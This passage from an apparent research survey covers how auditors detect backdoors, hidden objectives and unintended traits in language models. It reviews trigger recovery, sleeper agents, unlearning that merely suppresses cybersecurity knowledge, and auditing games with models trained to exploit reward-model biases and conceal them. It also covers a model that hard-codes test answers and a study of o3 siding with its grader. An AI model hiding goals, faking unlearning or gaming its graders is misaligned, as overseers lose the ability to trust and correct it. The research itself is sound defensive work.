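Gradient-based search for an effective phrase never recovered the real trigger, only phrases that had the same effect by other means. The most successful method, which measured how sharply a token disconnects the refusal signal from the weights that normally produce it, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. These backdoors came from quick, conventional fine-tuning, without the cryptographic constructions that can in theory defeat any efficient search. A related abstract, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, likewise reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor, on a benchmark that also includes a backdoor designed to evade detection.

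Other approaches look for traces that the planted behaviour leaves in the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that sleeper agents tend to memorise their poisoned training data, so methods for extracting memorised text can make a model leak examples that contain the trigger. They also found distinctive patterns in attention and output probabilities when a trigger is present, and built a scanner that uses both findings. Memorisation helps the auditor find the trigger in this case, although it usually makes a mechanism harder to describe.

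If a trigger is a situation, such as the year being 2028, instead of a fixed phrase, there might be no such string to extract. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers by learning vectors that make a model perform the bad action and comparing them with the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Their method extends an earlier one from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which detected backdoors that its author had planted in a small model on a simple arithmetic task. Qin and colleagues could work out the trigger in models with toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

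### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Many of these searches examine the suspect model alone. If the auditor also has the original model, comparing the two narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed. Shone and Dunlap did this in the second part of their study, examining what makes each neuron fire, what it adds to the model's output and how its fine-tuned version differs from the original.

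Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. If fine-tuning strengthens a neuron that has always promoted words about cooking, an auditor can use the neuron's old label to help explain the new behaviour, without first training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples.

Research on other parts of the network supports the same conclusion. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on a family of models whose developers had planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. The attention heads that responded to a trigger largely overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. Someone searching such a model for a suspicious new component would find very little, because the trigger works mostly through existing ones.

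The most detailed account of how well the neuron comparison works comes from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers collected 68 sets of small weight changes that adapt a language model, 63 of them from public sources. Fifty-eight of the adapted models had a hidden behaviour, such as belief in a false fact or knowledge of a secret word that the model would hint at but never say. The other ten were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools, without being told what any model had learned.

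The auditor was right in 40% of the audits when it had only the models' outputs. This rose to 61% when it could also push each model along the direction in which fine-tuning had changed it most, and neuron readings brought it to 75%. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only in the year 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

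That case weakens the concern that a mechanism cannot be detected until someone supplies its trigger. The trigger had left a trace in the weights, and comparing the model with the original was enough to expose it. But the auditor was still wrong in a quarter of the audits, and the 75% success rate covers only models that had a hidden behaviour. The method also needs a clean earlier version of the model, which does not exist for a backdoor that entered during pretraining. Small adaptations may also be easier to interpret than the results of longer or different training.

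### Unlearning that works like a trigger

In tests of unlearning that covered 23 public models, Shone and Dunlap also found trigger-like mechanisms that nobody had deliberately planted. The neurons involved helped to show how a model can hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge without losing it.

The usual test is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some unlearned models chose the right letter only about 25% of the time, as they would by guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 新智元 reports that, by this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

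In some of the models, including those that looked most successful on the usual test, cybersecurity text acted as a trigger that disrupted the internal computation. Others seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and then suppress it near the output. Certain neurons that are active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with one method. In a few models, returning several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

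For two methods, the researchers found that unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one shared direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Such a mechanism is compact and easy to find by comparing the models, but someone who tested only the outputs would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

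The developers wanted the model to perform poorly on one kind of text and normally on everything else. A switch that responds to that kind of text achieves both, and it requires a much smaller change than finding and erasing thousands of separate facts. The training objective covered only the model's outputs, not how it produced them. Similar conditional mechanisms may therefore arise wherever developers train for different behaviour in a recognisable context, even when there is no attacker and nobody intends to deceive.

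### Removing one backdoor and suppressing others

Backdoors that share internal mechanisms might also disappear together. Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight triggers in each of six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Two triggers switched the language, two changed the sentiment, two changed the text to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other seven still worked.

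In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, as did removing the trigger for either capitals or lower case. Training for the same 20 steps on text without triggers did not, so the suppression was not just ordinary forgetting. In every model, however, fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived the removal of other kinds, with success rates close to 100% in Llama 3.1 8B. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a general change of style.

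Bouger and colleagues compared backdoor removals by measuring how much each one shifts the activations of every attention head and MLP block on text that contains a given trigger. The distance between two removals is the sum of the absolute differences between their shifts. Suppose that removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and removing the German one shifts them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The distance between these removals is 0.2. If removing a fixed-sentence backdoor shifts the same components by 0, 0.1 and 0.6, its distance from the French removal is 1.1. When two removals were close, removing one backdoor could also suppress the other.

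This suggests that developers could defend against unknown triggers by planting backdoors of their own and later removing them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's. The defence would help most against behaviours that use the same components as the planted ones, but a developer who doesn't know what the attacker wanted can't check whether they do. The experiments also measured success by the models' outputs, and the results on unlearning suggest that a backdoor can remain in the weights after its trigger stops working.

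## Experiments that train the same behaviour in different ways

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons and found most of the behaviours that people had planted through small weight changes. Their success may depend on how the behaviours were planted. To check, researchers can train the same behaviour into several models by different methods, make sure the models all show it about equally often, and compare how easily tools find it. If consistent behaviour guaranteed a findable mechanism, the tools should work about equally well on every model.

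### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

The suspicion that planted behaviours are too easy to read comes largely from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that present false facts as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Others had learned to give risky advice, to love cats or to hint at a secret word. The method has three steps:

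1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 ordinary texts, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average each difference over all the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts.

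Averaging over texts cancels whatever depends on a particular text and leaves what the fine-tuned model adds to all of them. At the most revealing token, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the kind of model. When the researchers steered the model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

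They then gave these readings to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained on. With the readings and five prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the readings, it identified only 39%, even with 50 prompts. However, the grading was lenient. The agent succeeded if it recognised that a model had learned about cake baking, for instance, even if it didn't name a single false fact. For 30% of the models, it gave the much more detailed answer needed to score at least 4 out of 5.

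Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss on all of them by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, so in those two the constant representation had been raising the loss on ordinary text.

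This fits the theory of coherent gradients, under which a change that helps with every document grows fastest. But the tools detected the documents' shared subject, which is not necessarily the mechanism that makes the model recommend 450°F. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace.

Mixing other text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 synthetic documents had a large effect, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. One model, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well with mixed data. Mixing may therefore have hidden the behaviour, weakened it, or both. Researchers have to compare models that show the behaviour equally often to separate these explanations.

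### Three quirks and seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made that comparison. They trained models to have one of three harmless quirks: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and bringing up submarines when the subject is military. They used two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three kinds of training data:

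- example answers that show the quirk
- documents, such as news articles or advertisements, that work the quirk into their content
- pairs of answers to the same prompt, where only the preferred answer shows the quirk

Training on such pairs, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. All six add the quirk to a model whose training has already finished.

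The seventh method builds the quirk into ordinary training. OLMo's developers have published all its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its original DPO stage after altering or adding less than 2.5% of roughly 378,000 pairs, so that the data seemed to have favoured the quirk all along. This is closer to how an unwanted preference might arise in a commercial model.

The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the size of the training steps until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. On 435 test prompts about the relevant subject, the OLMo models gave false cake advice in roughly 30% of answers, favoured Italian food in about 12% and mentioned submarines in about 77%. Without this training, the rates were 3%, 3% and 21%. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average, and most were hard to guess from ordinary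 outputs. The exceptions were the submarine models trained on documents, which the researchers left out of the main comparison.

With repeats and variations, this gave 61 models. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on answers written by a "teacher" that had one of the quirks. A model can pick up hidden traits from another copy of itself, so they paired OLMo-based teachers with Gemma-based students, and vice versa. Most teachers were the trained models, but some were ordinary models prompted to show the quirk.

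### Four ways to look for a quirk

All four tools in the main comparison started from activation differences between the model with the quirk and an earlier version without it. Two of them translate these differences into words. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix, W, that gives every token a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this step early, to the activations h of an intermediate layer:

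logit lens = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of its activations, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The method works only if the intermediate layer already uses the same directions as the last one. Suppose an intermediate layer represents "submarine" as (1, 0), and later layers swap the two numbers, so that the output direction for "submarine" is (0, 1). The logit lens would read (1, 0) as some other word. The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used on neurons, first multiplies h by a matrix J that approximates the average effect of the later layers:

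Jacobian lens = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

In this example J swaps the numbers, so the lens correctly reads "submarine". At the last layer nothing is left to correct, so the two lenses agree. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens still reads only single tokens and works best in the middle layers. Szablewski and colleagues scored each lens by the total probability it gave to quirk-related words among its top 100. An AI judge that was told the quirk decided which words were related.

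They steered the model by adding the activation differences while it answered 20 prompts unrelated to any quirk. An AI investigator that didn't know the quirk compared the steered and unsteered answers and guessed what the quirk was.

The fourth tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, feed the activations in by adding them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens:

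new activation = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

Here h is the oracle's own activation and v is the one under study. If h has length 10 and v has length 2, v is multiplied by 5 before the addition, so that activations from any source are added at a suitable strength. The oracle trains on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about a model's hidden instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicts the words before or after the activations it receives.

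Karvonen and colleagues' oracle found the secret word in 21% of attempts on models trained to hide one, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though its training included no activations from fine-tuned models. But oracles often guess wrongly, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that an oracle might reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. This is less of a problem in Szablewski and colleagues' test, because their prompts did not mention the quirks. They asked the oracle only for general descriptions of the activations, and a separate AI investigator read these and guessed the quirk.

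### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

The submarine models based on OLMo show how large the differences can be. The table gives the logit lens results at the last layer, where the Jacobian lens gives the same results.

| Training method | Answers that mention submarines | Probability on quirk-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the original DPO stage | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
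| DPO afterwards, quirk data only | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Example answers, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Example answers, quirk data only | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The model that mentioned submarines most often was the hardest to interpret, with a score about a twentieth of the highest. No single training method produced the easiest model to interpret for every quirk. Among the cake models, only the two trained on documents scored above 0.1% at the same layer.

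Activation oracles gave similar results. On average, they led the investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% for students of trained teachers. The students' average was lower for every quirk and both base models, although the gap ranged from 5 to 55 percentage points. The rate was lowest for students of DPO teachers, at 5.6%. It was 10.8% for models with the quirk built into the original DPO stage, which were one of the two hardest kinds to read with oracles and steering in almost every comparison.

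Szablewski and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned directly on a quirk are easy to read partly because the training data are written in an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it can acquire the quirk without the style. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Learning from a teacher also does not always hide a quirk. Students were fairly easy to read when their teachers had only been told to show the quirk, though some of these students also showed it on unrelated prompts.

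Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to read in two, made it substantially easier in two and left it about the same in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that even a little unrelated text reliably weakens the traces. Some of the disagreement may arise because the newer study compared models that showed the behaviour at the same rate, and those trained on mixed data often needed more training to reach it. The experiments also used different kinds of training data and different tests. The newer study's unrelated answers contained many duplicates, so its results don't establish what mixing does in general.

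When the researchers regenerated the data for the submarine quirk with a language model, the new models showed the quirk about as often as the original ones but were generally harder to interpret. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training method produced the models that were easiest to interpret. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to interpret.

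Access to the earlier model was often essential. Without it, the logit lens gave quirk-related words at most about 0.001% of the probability at the last layer of the submarine models. Sparse autoencoders did badly even with that access. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve models scored above the level the researchers expected from noise. Prompts about military subjects raised all five submarine models above that level, but an auditor would have to know which subject to try. The researchers tested only one autoencoder, with about 16,000 dictionary entries, so a larger one might have done better.

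These results contradict the inference that a consistent behaviour can be found, at least with the tools in the study. They don't show that the hard-to-read models had more complicated mechanisms. A quirk might depend on a few weights that have no detectable effect on unrelated prompts, or on tiny changes spread through the whole network, and the tests could not distinguish these cases.

The models were also small and the quirks harmless. Large models might represent a behaviour such as deception quite differently from a liking for Italian food. Even the most realistic method was a deliberate change to only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that enter earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

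### What blind auditors found

Auditing games use larger models and more worrying behaviours. One group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams uncovered a hidden objective.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented research paper. The invented paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide what it was doing.

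AI agents that later played the same game could succeed with a sparse autoencoder, but only if its training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped partly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents, without revealing much about how the model used what it had learned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a tool that did not need those documents. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions from which the rebuilt activation ĥ comes close to the original activation h, using this measure of error:

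error = (length of h − ĥ)²

An AI agent with this tool and chat access to the model could identify the hidden objective without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general data revealed individual biases but not the idea behind them, and didn't reliably improve the agents' results.

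However, the tool had an advantage because both of its parts started as copies of the audited model, so their weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. The tool did not help agents find more of the individual biases, and its descriptions often included false details. The descriptions also depended on the layer, and those from a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

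Showing how results depend on training requires more than one model, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the *Lottery* study. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it (example conversations or synthetic documents) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

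An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct. With only a chat interface, it succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied text openings, the audited model continued them without the usual chat format, and the agent read the results.

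Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on example conversations. After the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% for the hardest.

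Some failures came from the agent rather than the tools. In one case, the model had learned to fake solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the problems' input and output format, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might have found it with the same evidence, so the results depend on the agent's skill as well as on how readable the models were.

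Sheshadri and colleagues also did not match how often the models showed each behaviour, so some models may have been easier to audit simply because they showed the behaviour more often. *AuditBench* is therefore weaker evidence than the *Lottery* study about how training affects readability. But it shows that differences between training methods also matter in a model with 70 billion parameters and when the auditor can question the model directly.

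### From planted to natural behaviour

The detection rate matters most when a tool finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden quirk, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool detects 91% of such quirks, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 8%. At the oracles' average detection rate of 41.1% for directly trained models, the probability falls only to 37%. At the 16.3% rate for students, it falls only to 46%, so the search provides very little information.

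To use any of these rates, the auditor has to know which planted behaviours resemble the natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training methods best represent future models. In the *Lottery* study, the method most like ordinary training produced some of the hardest models to read, which is a good reason to expect tests on conventional model organisms to be too optimistic. Natural behaviours may also lack a clean earlier model for comparison. On the other hand, *AuditBench* trained its models to hide their behaviours, which ordinary training may not do. And the *Lottery* study didn't test the neuron readings that did well in Shone and Dunlap's audits.

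Tools can sometimes explain behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool indicated that, long before the model began its answer, it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers already had transcripts of the odd behaviour, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown quirk has to decide where to look.

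## Experiments on traits that training did not target

An auditor could decide where to look by considering what the reward is likely to have changed besides the behaviour it targeted. For example, rewarding a model for writing programs that run may also make it write more of the cheerful comments that happen to accompany them. A list of the behaviours developers rewarded would then leave out some that training strengthened.

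### An equation from evolutionary biology

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation describes how traits that training did not target change. The geneticist George Price published the equation in 1970 to track a trait's average from one generation to the next. Here the population is all the outputs a model might give, each with its probability, and a training step makes some outputs more probable and others less probable.

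Each output gets a score s for the trait, such as 1 if a program has cheerful comments and 0 if it doesn't. The factor w is the output's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The average of w over the old outputs is 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after. The trait level T is the average score. After the step, T equals the old average of w times the new score, and the new score is s plus whatever change the step made to it. Subtracting the old level gives:

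change in T = Cov(w, s) + E[w × change in s]

E is the average over the outputs before the step. Cov is the covariance, E[w × s] − E[w] × E[s], which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more common. Soubki and colleagues call the first term selection and the second transmission.

Suppose a model can write four programs, and the checker rewards those that run without looking at their comments.

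| Program | Probability before | w | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs, cheerful comments | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Runs, plain comments | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Crashes, cheerful comments | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Crashes, plain comments | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

The share of programs with cheerful comments rises from 40% to 44%. The covariance gives the same increase, since E[w × s] − E[w] × E[s] = 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04. The comments spread because 60% of the programs that run have them, compared with 20% of those that crash. If similar steps continue, the share climbs towards 60% and stops there, once the model no longer writes programs that crash. Soubki and colleagues call a trait like this a hitchhiker. Their example from biology is the floppy ears and spotted coats that developed in foxes the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness.

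The transmission term is zero in this example because a cheerful comment is still cheerful after the step. It can be nonzero when researchers measure a trait inside the model. Suppose they score cheerfulness by the activation along a fixed direction, and the training step slightly rotates the model's representation, so that the first program now scores 0.9 instead of 1. The transmission term is then 0.36 × −0.1 = −0.036, and the measured level rises by only 0.004. An auditor relying on this measurement would conclude that almost nothing had changed, even though cheerful programs had become noticeably more common.

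### How fast a hitchhiker spreads

Many developers now use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model answers the same prompt several times, and training favours each answer according to how far its reward lies above the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If w − 1 is proportional to this standardised reward, with a constant k, the selection term becomes:

change in T = k × (correlation between trait and reward) × (standard deviation of the trait)

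For the four programs, k is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, which again gives 0.04. The standard deviation is much smaller for rare traits, about 0.1 for a trait in 1% of outputs and 0.001 for a trait in one in a million outputs. Rare traits therefore spread very slowly at first, and a trait that never appears can't spread this way.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning to forecast how reinforcement learning will change a model that has finished supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The starting model was informative about later behaviour, but some behaviours became far more or less common during reinforcement learning. Forecasts improved when the developers combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. The reward's correlation with itself is 1, so the formula predicts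 that reward rises by k times its standard deviation, where k is a constant. With k fitted on a single run, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. The developers deliberately rewarded the things that improved, so this result does not show how well anyone can forecast traits that training did not target.

### Correct sums and wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers. A hidden quality determined the chance of reward, and the trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

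They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. The prompt also included someone's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version of the training, and a control version had no suggestions.

The researchers tested each model on 512 questions with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints.

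The reward for following hints makes this result less surprising. Following a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing among four options, but following one that is right half the time earns twice as much reward. A model that can't do the sums reliably therefore benefits from following the more accurate hints. This habit is an unintended shortcut, which the first link of the argument already covers. The cheerful comments in the four-program example are different because they earn no reward.

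The Price estimate of the final change differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every version. This agreement is weak evidence for any theory of training, because the Price equation follows from the definitions and would hold for any update. It mainly shows that researchers can estimate the equation's terms from samples. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

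Their other experiment provides better evidence about forecasting. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on school maths problems and tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features. Before training, five features activated more strongly in correct answers, five activated more strongly in wrong ones, and five had no correlation with correctness. During training, activation generally increased in the first group, decreased in the second, and stayed close to its starting level in the third. Most of the change happened within about five training steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

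The researchers trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so the same text always produced the same dictionary activations. Any changes in activations must therefore have come from the model writing different text, and they are not evidence for or against new mechanisms. The study also excluded dictionary entries that were active in fewer than 10% of samples, which leaves out the rare traits that would be hardest to notice.

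### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The team checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. A model can train on many tasks at once, each with its own way of earning reward. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many task settings, such as working out what will be rewarded and doing that.

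To see why, suppose each training step multiplies the odds of every strategy rewarded in that step by 1.001, and training lasts 10,000 steps. The odds of a general strategy, which works in every environment, grow by a factor of about 22,000. With two environments, a local trick that works in only one of them is rewarded in 5,000 steps, so its odds grow by a factor of about 150. With four environments, it is rewarded in 2,500 steps, and its odds grow by a factor of about 12. A general strategy that starts out 1,000 times rarer than each local trick would therefore still be rarer after training on two environments, but more common after training on four.

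*Physics of RL*, a post with an earlier toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at first. A comment on the post adds that learning in one environment has to transfer to the others. If reasoning about rewards in a coding task did nothing to encourage it in a maths task, the general strategy would lose its advantage. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes an opposing effect, "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which habits that are already common get more practice.

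Variety might also help interpretability. In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* studied a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, and proposed that such networks become more interpretable as their environments become more diverse. The two predictions are consistent because, in both, a few general mechanisms replace many local tricks. If both are right, the easiest mechanisms to find could include some that developers did not want.

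### Measuring reward-seeking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. In a well-known example of reward hacking, a game-playing program steered its boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts on the conclusion. It may behave well as long as it expects a grader to catch bad behaviour.

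Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a test for this. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader prefers a certain feature of code while the developer's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The features were harmless matters of style, such as two ways of writing a loop. The measure is the difference between the copies:

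grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate when the developer prefers it

If the first copy uses the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. Familiarity alone can't explain this gap, because both copies were given a lot of text about the feature. A model that sided with its developer would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied the test at several points during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation changed much less. The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Its belief about the grader strongly affected whether a late version kept the promise, but had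 much less effect on an early version.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points on one feature, up from 33 before that training. When the researchers trained models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, the test on short programming tasks identified the favoured party each time.

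vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The failure weakens any claim that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking, including Meinke's statement that models now converge on it. It does not refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in size, data and amount of reinforcement learning.

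Training did change a related habit in Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model remarked that someone might be testing it. These remarks were almost absent after pretraining, rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning, fell steeply with preference training and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled them. So one family of models can pick up a grader-related habit without measurably prioritising its grader.

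Both habits are fairly regular, in that they appear across many tasks and outside researchers can measure them. But the o3 test found reward-seeking by changing the model's beliefs and watching its outputs, which gives little evidence of whether the mechanism is compact. Researchers also had to suspect reward-seeking before they could test for it.

### Rewards with little or no information

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from the OLMo and Llama families improved little or not at all with random rewards.

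The researchers traced the improvement to a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 10% can exceed the limit by rising above 12%, and further upward pushes then have no effect, but downward pushes still do. A token at 90% can never exceed its limit, which would be 108%, so upward pushes on it always have an effect. On balance, random pushes therefore favour what the model already tends to do. This model already wrote its reasoning as computer code in about 65% of its answers, which tended to make them more accurate. Random rewards raised that share to more than 90%.

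That change was systematic even though the reward contained no information. To predict it, someone would have had to study the update rule and the model's existing habits.

Chance can also change how often a trait appears. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, four succeed, and four contain a trait that has nothing to do with success. Of the 70 equally likely arrangements, 36 split the trait evenly between successes and failures, and the other 34 push its frequency up or down. Over 1,000 steps, random pushes of equal size typically add up to only about 32 pushes in one direction, while a consistent correlation between the trait and success adds up to 1,000. Chance should matter most where the reward does not depend on the trait, or where a small early change affects later rewards.

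Zhong (2026) created the second situation in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. After each answer, Qwen3.5-2B chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Zhong did 60 runs of 600 steps each. Half the runs used a question inviting the model to shape itself, and half used a plain request for a grade. The prompts, mostly about the model itself, came in the same order in every run.

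No two runs produced quite the same behaviour. One model claimed human-like feelings, another talked like a Party loyalist, and others expressed love for the universe or wrote strings of hyphenated words. One repeatedly praised its own answer as complete and worthy of full marks. The untrained model always said it was Qwen3.5, but the trained ones claimed identities ranging from Llama 3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Each model was largely consistent in its answers to different questions. Zhong calls this a toy project. Many of the models had also learned to answer "yes" to almost any question, so their claims of consciousness may mean little.

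Feedback probably explains the variety. If a model happens to start praising itself, the change can also raise its later ratings, which reinforce the praise. An auditor might well find the resulting persona, because it affects so many answers. But nobody could have predicted from the prompts and the reward rule which persona a given run would produce.

A vague reward can still produce fairly uniform behaviour. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes training two models to stop identifying themselves as language models, without telling them what to be instead. Most of the Mistral 7B runs ended with the same persona, a Catholic American woman, while Llama 3.1 8B produced a broader range, mostly rural working-class Americans. The new personas seem to have come from the starting models.

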